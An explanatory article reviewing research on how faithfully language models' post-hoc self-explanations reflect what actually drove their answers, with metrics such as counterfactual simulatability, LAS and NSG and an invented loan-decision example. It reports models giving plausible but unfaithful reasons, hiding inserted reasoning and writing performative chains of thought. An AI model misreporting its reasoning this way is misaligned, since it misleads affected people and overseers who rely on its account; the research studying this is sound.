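# Faithfulness of language models' post-hoc explanations of their own decisions

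## What post-hoc explanations are and what makes one faithful

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. People use them to answer questions and, increasingly, to make or advise on decisions about job applicants, patients and borrowers. If someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it will usually reply with a fluent reason. Researchers call this reply a self-explanation, and a post-hoc explanation when the model writes it after giving the answer. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually determined the answer.

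Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications, and the model refuses someone who earns 30,000 a year. When the applicant asks why, the model writes that the income is too low. This is true, since the bank's guidelines recommend an income of at least 40,000 for a loan of this size. It is also the reason most loan officers would give, so the applicant will probably accept it. Someone then resubmits the application with the income doubled to 60,000, and the model refuses again. When they restore the original income and change only the postcode, the model approves. The explanation was true and plausible, but it was unfaithful because the postcode decided the outcome, not the income. As a result, the applicant may spend two years increasing their income and still be refused, and the bank doesn't learn that its system treats applicants differently by neighborhood.

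If the model had written that it refused because of the postcode, the explanation would have been faithful, but the decision would have been just as bad. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make the same point about errors in general in *From Plausible to Actionable*, writing that a model can answer wrongly and still give a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example similar to the loan case. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. These facts were correct. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it is not.

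### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Neither term was new, but Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers kept measuring one and reporting the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

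Tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's ratings of explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to rate faithfulness would not need the explanation. Such ratings measure plausibility instead. Tests also should not score an explanation against the correct answer or a human's reasons for it, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and a human's reasons for the right answer don't explain why a model gave the wrong one. Chen and colleagues later found that the plausibility of an explanation did not correlate with how accurately readers could use it to predict the model's other answers.

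Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation compresses a large calculation into a few words and loses information, so there will always be some input on which it doesn't match the model. Finding such a counterexample shows little, because every explanation method has them. They proposed asking how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The invented bank model, for instance, might refuse anyone who earns under 20,000, wherever they live. For an applicant who earns 15,000 and lives in an unobjectionable postcode, "the income is too low" would be a faithful explanation, even though it is word for word the same as the unfaithful one. They left open how to measure degrees of faithfulness, and much of the later work on self-explanations attempts to do so.

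### How a model produces an explanation

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating what piece of text is likely to come next, given everything before it. In the loan case, it receives the application and writes a refusal. When the applicant asks for a reason, the model uses the same procedure to write an explanation based on the application, the refusal and the question. The procedure does not require the model to use the calculation that produced the refusal. The application shows a modest income, and many documents in the training data connect modest incomes with refused loans, so even a model that had no part in the decision could write the same explanation.

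*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a post-hoc explanation as a separate computation that might never use the internal representation behind the decision. Training puts little pressure on the model to make its explanations more faithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute the fluency of self-explanations partly to the breadth of human writing that models learn from and partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model toward replies that people rate highly. Raters can judge whether a reason makes sense, but they can't compare it with the model's internal calculation.

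A model's explanation can differ from the process that produced its answer even when the model has no motive to mislead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal activity of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum roughly while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing them.

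Sarkar (2024) takes the strongest position in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. He calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain, and argues that a model cannot report its own prediction process if it has no access to information about that process. The conclusion follows if the model has no such access, but that condition might fail in two ways.

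The same network produces both the answer and the explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that a model could in principle simulate its own decision while explaining it, for instance by working out what it would decide if the income in its input were higher. They also cite earlier work that found models poor at this.

The other is that a model's internal states persist after it writes a word, and later calculations can use them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether they do. He placed an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in a Claude model's reply and asked about it, and the model answered that the word was an accident. He then repeated the trial, but first inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the model's activations at a point before the reply.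 This time the model answered that the word was intended. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the earlier internal state. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar comparison between stored intent and written text in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

These results show that "cannot" is too strong, but not that self-explanations are trustworthy. Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm; in a related experiment, the best models detected a concept planted in their activations only about 20 percent of the time. It is also much easier for a model to recognize that it did not mean to write "bread" than to identify which line of a loan application determined its decision. A searching tone does not show that a model has identified the real reason. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) collected explanations from six leading models after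 revealing their mistakes in judging authors' ages, and the model that described the underlying bias most fluently was also the most biased.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Models also write reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from post-hoc explanation by order. With chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning from the input and then produces the answer conditioned on both. With a post-hoc explanation, the model answers first, so the explanation can't help to cause the answer as a chain of thought can. The order also matters for testing, because asking for reasons in advance may change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the effect of such requests on accuracy as a sign of this.

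However, reasoning that comes before an answer does not necessarily affect it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the moment when a model's internal activity settled on an answer with the moment when the answer appeared in its reasoning. The two often diverged across nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems, most commonly because the model kept writing reasoning after the answer had settled. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that a model that is confident from the start gains little from the effort of deriving the answer again, which favors reasoning that justifies the answer it already has. Its main experiments did not use models trained specifically to reason, and attempts to change the answer of the one such model tested had little success.

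Those reasoning models make the distinction even less clear. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes their output as a reasoning trace between special markers, followed by the final answer. If the user then asks why the model gave that answer, the explanation is post-hoc with respect to the answer, but it could in principle be an honest summary of the long trace that came before it.

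A model's explanation often doesn't match the reasoning in its trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning into models' traces and found that it changed their outputs. When asked to explain the changed outputs, the models didn't acknowledge the inserted reasoning in over 90 percent of the cases that used extreme hints. The mismatch can also arise without tampering. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) checked for models that guess in the trace and then give the user what looks like a careful derivation. The most workable way to classify explanations is still by their position relative to the answer, so an explanation that follows the answer is post-hoc whether or not a trace came before it.

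### Why there is no answer key

An explanation normally can't be checked against a record of what determined the answer, because no readable record exists. The decision in the loan case would consist of billions of arithmetic operations, none of them labeled "income" or "postcode". Many companies also let outsiders exchange text with a model but not inspect its internal computation. Researchers who can inspect it still see only part of it. Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand what the method shows for a prompt of some tens of words.

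*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that whether an explanation is faithful depends on the particular model's decisions and on how they change when the input changes. So no one could compile a list of right explanations once and reuse it. For example, "The postcode decided it" may be right for one version of the bank's model but wrong for the next.

Researchers can sometimes get around the problem by training a model to decide for reasons they have chosen. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to give set weights to different attributes when choosing between options. The weights the models then used closely tracked the targets, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, and the weights they reported correlated meaningfully with the ones they used. Reports from the same models without this training showed almost no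 correlation with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge of what people tend to prefer cannot account for the result. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes report what drives its choices. But the test requires knowing the weights in advance, and a bank that deploys someone else's model does not know them.

Testers therefore mostly look at behavior. An explanation implies how the model will treat counterfactual inputs, meaning variants of the original input, and anyone who can submit an input can check those implications. If low income was the reason for the refusal, a sufficiently higher income should change the outcome. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this into the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Critics object that such checks establish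 only that a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A single check is also weak evidence, since models can give different answers to the same input on different runs. The second refusal at 60,000 would be stronger evidence if it recurred over many attempts.

### Four forms of explanation

What a tester can check depends on the form of the explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates three forms with the sentence "I hate waking up early", which a model has classified as negative. The model could name the important word, "hate". It could return the sentence with that word masked, or it could propose an edit, "I love waking up early", that would reverse the classification. The fourth form is the ordinary one, a reason in free text. In the invented loan case the four would look like this:

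| Form | What the model writes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason | "The income is too low." | A predictor reads the reason and guesses the model's decisions on other applications, and the tester compares the guesses with what the model does. |
| List of important words | "income", "30,000" | The tester masks the listed words and checks whether the model can still decide. |
| Redacted text | The application with the income masked | The tester submits the model's redacted version and checks whether the model can still decide. |
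| Proposed edit | The application with the income raised to 45,000 | The tester submits the edited version and checks whether the model now approves. |

The invented model would do badly on every row, since it refuses this postcode at any income and with the income masked.

Madsen and colleagues ran a check of the last kind on Llama2, an earlier Meta model, which had rejected a résumé for a senior software job. They asked the model for an edit of five words or fewer that would change its answer, and it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. They then submitted the edited résumé in a new session, and the model answered yes. In the original session, it might have answered yes merely because they had asked for an edit that would produce that answer.

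A free-text reason is harder to check because it does not give a changed input to submit. For example, "The income is too low" does not specify how much would be enough or whether anything else counted. Someone has to work out what the reason implies for other applicants, then compare that with the model's behavior.

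## Predicting a model's other answers from its explanation

Chen and colleagues developed a repeatable procedure for testing free-text reasons. It measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a predictor who has read an explanation can guess the explained model's answers to counterfactual inputs. The predictor can be a person or another model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The explained model answers a question and gives an explanation.
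2. A language model reads the question, answer and explanation, and writes related questions whose answers someone should be able to guess from the explanation. These are the counterfactual inputs.
3. The predictor reads the original question, the answer and the explanation. For each new question, the predictor either infers what the explained model will answer or declares that the explanation gives no basis for a guess.
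4. The tester puts the new questions to the explained model and compares its answers with the predictor's.

In the BLT example, the new questions were whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, whether it is hard to find a pepperoni pizza there, and whether it is easy to find a café. GPT-4's explanation about pork implies a yes to the first two. It doesn't bear on cafés, so the predictor labels the third question impossible to infer and the tester leaves it out. GPT-4 answered "no" to the pork belly question, which counts against the explanation.

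### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Precision is the share of inferable questions on which the predictor was right. If *s* is the number of counterfactual inputs for which the predictor could infer an answer, and *m* is the number of those on which the inference matched the model's real answer, then:

precision = m / s

Generality measures how varied the inferable inputs are. An explanation that rests on "Humans do not consume meat" has implications for more kinds of question than one that rests on "Muslims do not consume pork". If α(x′, x″) is the similarity between two inferable inputs, then:

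generality = 1 − [sum of α(x′, x″) over all ordered pairs of different inputs] / [s(s − 1)]

The fraction is the average similarity between two inputs. Chen and colleagues calculated similarity in three ways. The simplest divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "is" and "the". The pork belly and pepperoni questions share "find" and "Casablanca" out of eight distinct words, so their similarity is 2/8. If they were the only inferable questions, generality would be 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

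In the invented loan case, suppose a language model reads the explanation "The income is too low" and then writes ten new applications. The original applicant earned 30,000, and the recommended income for a loan of that size was 40,000.

| Invented counterfactual applications | Number | Predictor's inference | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode, lower income | 5 | Refuse | Refuse |
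| Same postcode, income of 60,000 | 1 | Approve | Refuse |
| Same postcode, higher income, larger loan | 4 | Cannot infer | Not counted |

Six applications are inferable and the predictor is right about five, so precision is 5/6, or about 83 percent. The explanation is unfaithful, since the postcode decided the outcome, but it scores high because five of the six applications lowered the income, and the model would have refused those whatever its reason. If all six had raised the income to 60,000 or more, the same explanation would have scored 0/6.

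In their 2023 preprint, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which counterfactual inputs the tester generates, and they recommend that users and developers choose the kinds they care about. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared several ways of changing StrategyQA questions, such as substituting a related word or reversing an assumption. The benefit of reading an explanation varied with the method, and no method gave the largest benefit throughout.

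Another problem with the loan example is that a predictor who ignored the explanation and repeated the original refusal would have been right about all six applications. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well predictors do without the explanation, but Mayne and colleagues later did.

### What the predictor may assume

People can disagree about what an explanation implies. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model would compare the two lifespans. Others thought it did not, because the explanation does not mention turtles or sharks.

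To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues asked predictors to judge entailment, meaning whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply a particular answer to the new question. The explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the explanation is "Omnivores can eat meat", the predictor should decline to guess, because eating meat doesn't imply using chopsticks. Predictors must follow the explanation even where it is wrong. If a model's explanation includes the
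claim that an elephant weighs about one pound, the predictor should expect the model to answer that an elephant can't defeat a tiger.

The chopsticks inference also needs a fact that the explanation leaves out, that pigs are omnivores. If the explained model has that fact wrong, it could answer that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues told predictors to fill such gaps with human knowledge, because checking whether the model has the relevant facts right for every question would take too long. Some of the errors that lower precision therefore come from the model's factual mistakes rather than from unfaithful explanations. Someone who relies on the explanation would be misled either way, and precision measures how often that happens.

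Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be human. A complete list of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict the model's answers. An explanation can therefore score badly on simulatability either because it is unfaithful or because people can't work out what follows from it.

Human predictors are expensive, so Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace them on two datasets, StrategyQA and Stanford Human Preference (SHP). StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In SHP, the model picks the more helpful of two replies to an online post. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, people agreed with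 one another at 0.504 and with GPT-4 at 0.486. On SHP, the figures were 0.265 and 0.296. GPT-3.5 agreed with people less than GPT-4 did, at 0.339 on StrategyQA and 0.058 on SHP.

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On SHP this was a low standard, since people often disagreed about what an explanation implied. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the predictor for SHP and kept human predictors for StrategyQA, where three people who had passed a qualifying test judged each question.

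### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Before comparing models, Chen and colleagues checked that their procedure could detect bad explanations. They took StrategyQA questions that the explained model had answered correctly and forced it to explain the wrong answer instead. Ordinary post-hoc explanations had a precision of 83.4 percent on these questions, compared with 38.2 percent for the forced explanations. Guessing yes or no at random would give about 50 percent, so the forced explanations made predictors do worse than chance.

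The gap is large, but this distinction is easy. In the invented loan case, a forced explanation would be something like "The income is high enough", and predictors would wrongly expect approvals. "The income is too low" and "The postcode is wrong" are harder to tell apart, because both support the model's actual decision. The check with forced explanations doesn't establish that the procedure can distinguish between them.

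The main results, in percent, were:

| Explained model | StrategyQA, chain of thought | StrategyQA, post-hoc | SHP, chain of thought | SHP, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

These figures describe models from 2023, which newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's by 5.5 points on StrategyQA and 6.5 on SHP. Chen and colleagues warn that model size may not explain the difference, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

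They had expected chain of thought to be more precise than post-hoc explanation, because the reasoning can influence the answer. But averaged over the two models, post-hoc explanations scored about 1.2 points higher on StrategyQA, and chain of thought scored 1.3 points higher on SHP. (The paper's text reverses these differences, but its table shows them as given here.) Hong and Roth later tested on StrategyQA again and also found no clear advantage for chain of thought.

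Explanations were more precise on SHP than on StrategyQA, even though the models answered fewer SHP questions correctly (66.7 percent versus 75.9 percent). Chen and colleagues conclude that easier tasks do not necessarily produce more precise explanations, and suggest that the complexity of the model's decision process matters more. But they used GPT-4 as the predictor on SHP and people on StrategyQA, which may explain part of the difference in precision.

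The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 has the same precision figures as the preprint and adds a comparison with people. Human annotators answered StrategyQA questions and explained their answers, then answered new questions that GPT-4 had generated from their explanations. Their explanations had a precision of 91.5 percent, compared with 82.8 percent for GPT-4's on the same examples. This suggests that GPT-4 had room to improve and that 100 percent is not a realistic target. However, the rule about filling gaps with human knowledge probably favored the human explanations, because their writers were more likely to share that knowledge.

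Chen and colleagues also compared precision with plausibility. For each question, they asked people to rate the plausibility of four explanations, one from each combination of model and method. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was practically zero (Pearson 0.012, Spearman 0.021). Noise in the ratings can't fully account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388 and 0.376. So picking the most convincing of several explanations of the same answer is unlikely to help someone predict the model's other answers. Chen and colleagues infer that training a model on human approval may not make its explanations more precise.

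Precision was also almost unrelated to generality, with correlations between −0.007 and 0.048. A general explanation may make someone confident about the model's answers to many inputs without making their predictions more accurate.

Later studies have kept the basic test but changed the models and the questions. Models still often make the predictions in place of people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as its main predictor. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied the test to unexpected behavior they found in real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers a short program would return in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating model tested whether the names "max" and "min" in the program had caused the error by changing them to "a" and "b". The error then appeared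 in only 1 of 30 responses.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

Earlier researchers usually asked predictors to guess the model's answer to the same input the explanation was about. This causes answer leakage. In the invented loan case, anyone who reads "The income is too low" can guess that the model refused the loan without seeing the application. A correct guess then shows only that the explanation matches the decision, which it would do whether or not income was the real reason.

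Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a way to correct for this. They used T5, a language model from Google, as the predictor and had it guess each answer three times: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If it was right from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. Their score, LAS, is:

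LAS₁ = average of (right with both − right with input alone) over leaking explanations

LAS₀ = the same average over non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose the invented bank collects 100 explanations, 90 of which leak. For those 90, the predictor is right 81 times from the application alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 10 percentage points. For the other 10, it is right 6 times from the application alone and 5 times with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (10 − 10)/2 = 0. Over all 100 explanations, the predictor gains 8 points, which could be mistaken for evidence that the explanations are informative.

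Hase and colleagues gave the groups equal weight because leaking explanations would otherwise dominate the result. They estimated that about 85 percent of human-written explanations leaked the answer in a dataset of common-sense questions, and about 97 percent did in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They did not consider leakage a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. The disadvantage of equal weighting is that half the score can depend on a few percent of the explanations.

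The adjustment made a large difference. Hase and colleagues trained several systems to answer questions and explain their answers. Given one system's explanations, the predictor guessed 93.7 percent of that system's SNLI answers correctly, but the system's LAS was −15.8 because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the predictor. Human-written explanations had an LAS of 4.3 on SNLI and 14.7 on the common-sense questions, compared with 6.7 and 10.3 for the best system.

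Three of the researchers then took the predictor's role for 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but their LAS scores for individual examples correlated less well (0.29). People were also better at predicting people, and models were better at predicting models, by an average of about 13 points. A model that stands in for a human predictor may therefore respond to an explanation differently from the people who will use it.

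Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. The ratings correlated poorly with LAS and depended most on whether an explanation revealed the answer. This may partly explain why plausibility is a poor guide, since people seem to rate an explanation highly when it points clearly to the answer, even if it tells them little else.

Chen and colleagues avoid direct leakage by asking about different inputs, so the explanation about BLTs doesn't contain GPT-4's answer about pork belly. However, the predictor still sees the original answer and can repeat it. Hong and Roth call this anchoring and describe it as a common failure when models act as predictors. It would be especially hard to notice in a set like the ten loan applications, where repeating the refusal happens to give the right answer.

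### Summaries and medical advice

The tests so far involve short answers, which a predictor can match exactly. But many people use language models to write longer texts, and nobody could predict the exact wording of a summary from an explanation of how the model writes summaries. Chen and colleagues suggested showing the predictor the model's real output among several fakes and asking which one fits the explanation. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether particular pieces of content appear in the new output.

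They first used GPT-4 Turbo to divide each explanation into small units of information. For a news summary, the units might be "key event" and "quotes". A new article counts as inferable if it contains all of them, and precision is the share of the units that also appear in the model's summary of that article:

precision = units of the explanation found in the new output / all units of the explanation

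In medical advice, a symptom in the patient's question leads to a recommendation instead of reappearing in the answer, so Limpijankit and colleagues added a step that separates the patient's details from the suggestions. The details have to appear in the new question, and precision is the share of suggestions that appear in the new advice. In the invented loan case, suppose the model also writes letters of advice and explains that it recommends a smaller loan and a co-signer to applicants with low incomes. If another low-income applicant receives a letter that recommends only a smaller loan, precision is 1/2.

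Human annotators obtained these results for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger evaluation used GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator and tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice. Post-hoc explanations were more precise than chain of thought for medical advice in all three models, but less precise for summaries. The human annotators had found post-hoc explanations more precise on both tasks, so the evidence still doesn't favor either method in general.

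Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skill-based tasks, such as summarizing, better than knowledge-based tasks, such as giving medical advice. Small changes to a medical question can also change the right answer. In their example, a model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly and exercise less intensely. If the person adds that they have just started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. Someone predicting the model's answer from its original explanation would still expect the original advice, because all the original symptoms are still present.

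With only two tasks, it is hard to separate this from other differences between them. The researchers instructed the models to explain summaries in abstract terms and medical advice in terms of the details of the patient's question. An explanation such as "include the key event" would fit almost any competent news summary. The high precision for summaries may therefore be due more to what news summaries have in common than to a model's ability to describe its own behavior.

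The medical scores are also less reliable. Annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo had divided 96 percent of the summary explanations correctly, but only 57 percent of the medical ones. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation had given it as a possible cause. It also had trouble writing suitable new medical questions. Annotators found only 52 of 90 inferable, compared with 74 of 76 new articles.

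Limpijankit and colleagues argue that these problems do not explain the low precision. When they gave the model its original explanation and told it to answer the new question accordingly, precision rose to 1.00. This shows that a model that follows its explanation can get a perfect score, but it doesn't rule out errors from the division into units. For example, GPT-4 Turbo may wrongly list a possible cause as a suggestion. A model that can see the explanation may repeat that cause and get credit for it. Without the explanation, the model might leave the cause out and lose the credit, even if its actual suggestions were the same.

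The scoring method also checks only for content mentioned in the explanation. The invented loan model gets full marks if it recommends a smaller loan and a co-signer, as its explanation leads people to expect, even if it also tells applicants from one postcode not to apply again.

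## Measuring how much an explanation adds to a prediction

High precision does not show that an explanation was useful, because the predictor might have guessed just as well without it, as in the invented set of ten loan applications. Real models can be fairly predictable without explanations too. Mayne and colleagues showed predictors one answer from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked how the model would answer a similar question. The predictors were right 74.6 percent of the time without the model's explanation and 82.4 percent of the time with it, so the explanations added 7.8 percentage points.

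### Simulatability gain and NSG

To separate the two, the tester has the predictor guess twice. Both times, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question. The explanation appears only in one of the two conditions. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The LAS score of Hase and colleagues already used this subtraction, but for guesses about the model's output on the input being explained. Mayne and colleagues apply it to counterfactual inputs. The subtraction can also measure how much information other than self-explanations helps prediction. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that read a model's internal activity, and these predictors did no better than those that saw only the conversation.

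The possible gain depends on where the predictor starts. A predictor who is right 95 percent of the time without the explanation can gain at most 5 points, however good the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

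An NSG of 1 means that predictors made no errors once they had the explanation. An NSG of 0 means that the explanation made no difference overall, and a negative NSG means that predictors did worse with it. Gain and NSG can rank models differently, as they do for these two invented loan models:

| Invented model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
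| Model A | 0.80 | 0.86 | 6 points | 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 10 points | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |

Across 100 applications, model B's explanations prevent ten wrong guesses and model A's prevent six. But without explanations, predictors make only 20 errors about model A, compared with 40 about model B, so model A's explanations prevent a larger share. The same reversal occurs in the real results. Explanations from Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a larger gain than those from Gemini 3 Flash (8.1 points versus 7.8) but a smaller NSG (29.2 percent versus 30.8 percent).

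A bank that wants to know how many more applicants would correctly anticipate its decisions should use the gain. NSG is better for comparing models when some are easier to predict than others, but it becomes unstable when predictors are nearly always right. If a predictor makes two errors in 100 guesses without the explanation, one more correct guess with it raises NSG by 0.50.

### The test of 18 models

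Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets. The models came from five families: Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Six of the datasets are tables of data about people, and the model predicts whether a patient has heart disease, a woman has diabetes, a breast cancer came back, an employee will leave soon, someone earns over $50,000, or a bank customer opened a term deposit. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the model chooses which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill.

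The researchers grouped numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and used templates to turn each table row into a short description. For the counterfactual inputs, they used other rows from the same table that differed from the original in at most two features, and made sure the rows around each original included a mix of true outcomes. Moral Machines has no fixed features, so its pairs contain the same kinds of characters in different numbers. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, for 7,000 in total.

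Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a list of the most important factors. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer came before or after the explanation, so the results mix post-hoc explanations with explanations written before the answer. Five models then served as predictors: gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and gemma-3-27B-it.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors on average. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and NSG from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so the best explanations removed slightly more than a third of the predictors' errors. These figures are averages over seven datasets, and a few models had a negative NSG on one of them, Moral Machines.

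Much of the improvement came from pairs of inputs to which the model gave the same answer. Without the explanation, predictors wrongly expected the small change in input to alter the answer on 17 to 39 percent of these pairs, depending on the predictor. That fell to 12 to 20 percent when they saw the explanation. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations correct a bias in the predictors.

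Explanations helped predictors less when the model's answer changed. With gpt-oss-20b as the predictor, accuracy rose by 17.2 points on the pairs with unchanged answers but by only 10.9 points overall, so on the other pairs it must have risen by less than 10.9 points or fallen. The other four predictors show the same pattern. This matters to an applicant who wants to know what would turn a refusal into an approval, because that depends on the cases where the answer changes.

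### The ceiling set by the model's own randomness

No explanation can make a model perfectly predictable if the model answers the same question differently on different runs. Suppose the invented model A departs from its usual decision on an application in one run out of ten. Even a predictor who knew every usual decision would be right only 90 percent of the time. Since accuracy without the explanation was 0.80, the highest NSG any explanation could reach is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50. Model A's NSG of 0.30 is more impressive when compared with this maximum than with 1.

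Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible NSG for two models by having each model answer the counterfactual questions many times. They then calculated the accuracy of a hypothetical predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer to each question. The highest possible NSG was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, whose measured NSG was 35.6 percent, and 91.0 percent for gemma-3-27B-it, whose measured NSG was 34.9 percent.

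Without explanations, predictors were wrong about Qwen3-32B on roughly 29 of every 100 questions. Explanations removed about ten of these errors, and about six were unavoidable because of randomness. Better explanations might have prevented the remaining twelve or so, although some of those errors may have occurred because predictors misread faithful explanations.

The ceiling matters when comparing versions of a model. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used NSG to study models after training that shortened their reasoning, with the chain of thought as the explanation. NSG mostly fell, mainly because the models had become less consistent. A tester who saw only the lower NSG might wrongly conclude that the models now described their decisions less accurately.

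A model could also report that its choice was random. In one Moral Machines case, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily between two equivalent outcomes. Mayne and colleagues point out that their test can't check this claim, because it compares a single guess with a single answer. They would have to ask GPT-5.2 the same question repeatedly and see whether its choice varied. Karvonen and colleagues do sample repeatedly, collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit to the prompt as changing the model's behavior if it moves the rate of that behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if it moves the rate by at most 15.

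### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. They found that about 5 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model.

However, their definition can count a case as highly misleading even if every predictor would have been wrong without the explanation. Suppose the invented loan model refuses someone and explains only that "the application is weak". The next applicant earns twice as much, and all five predictors would expect an approval with or without the explanation. If the model refuses again, the case counts as highly misleading, even though the explanation changed nobody's mind. The 5 to 15 percent therefore includes some explanations that failed to help but did no harm. Measuring how often explanations make predictions worse would require counting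 only the cases in which predictors did better without them.

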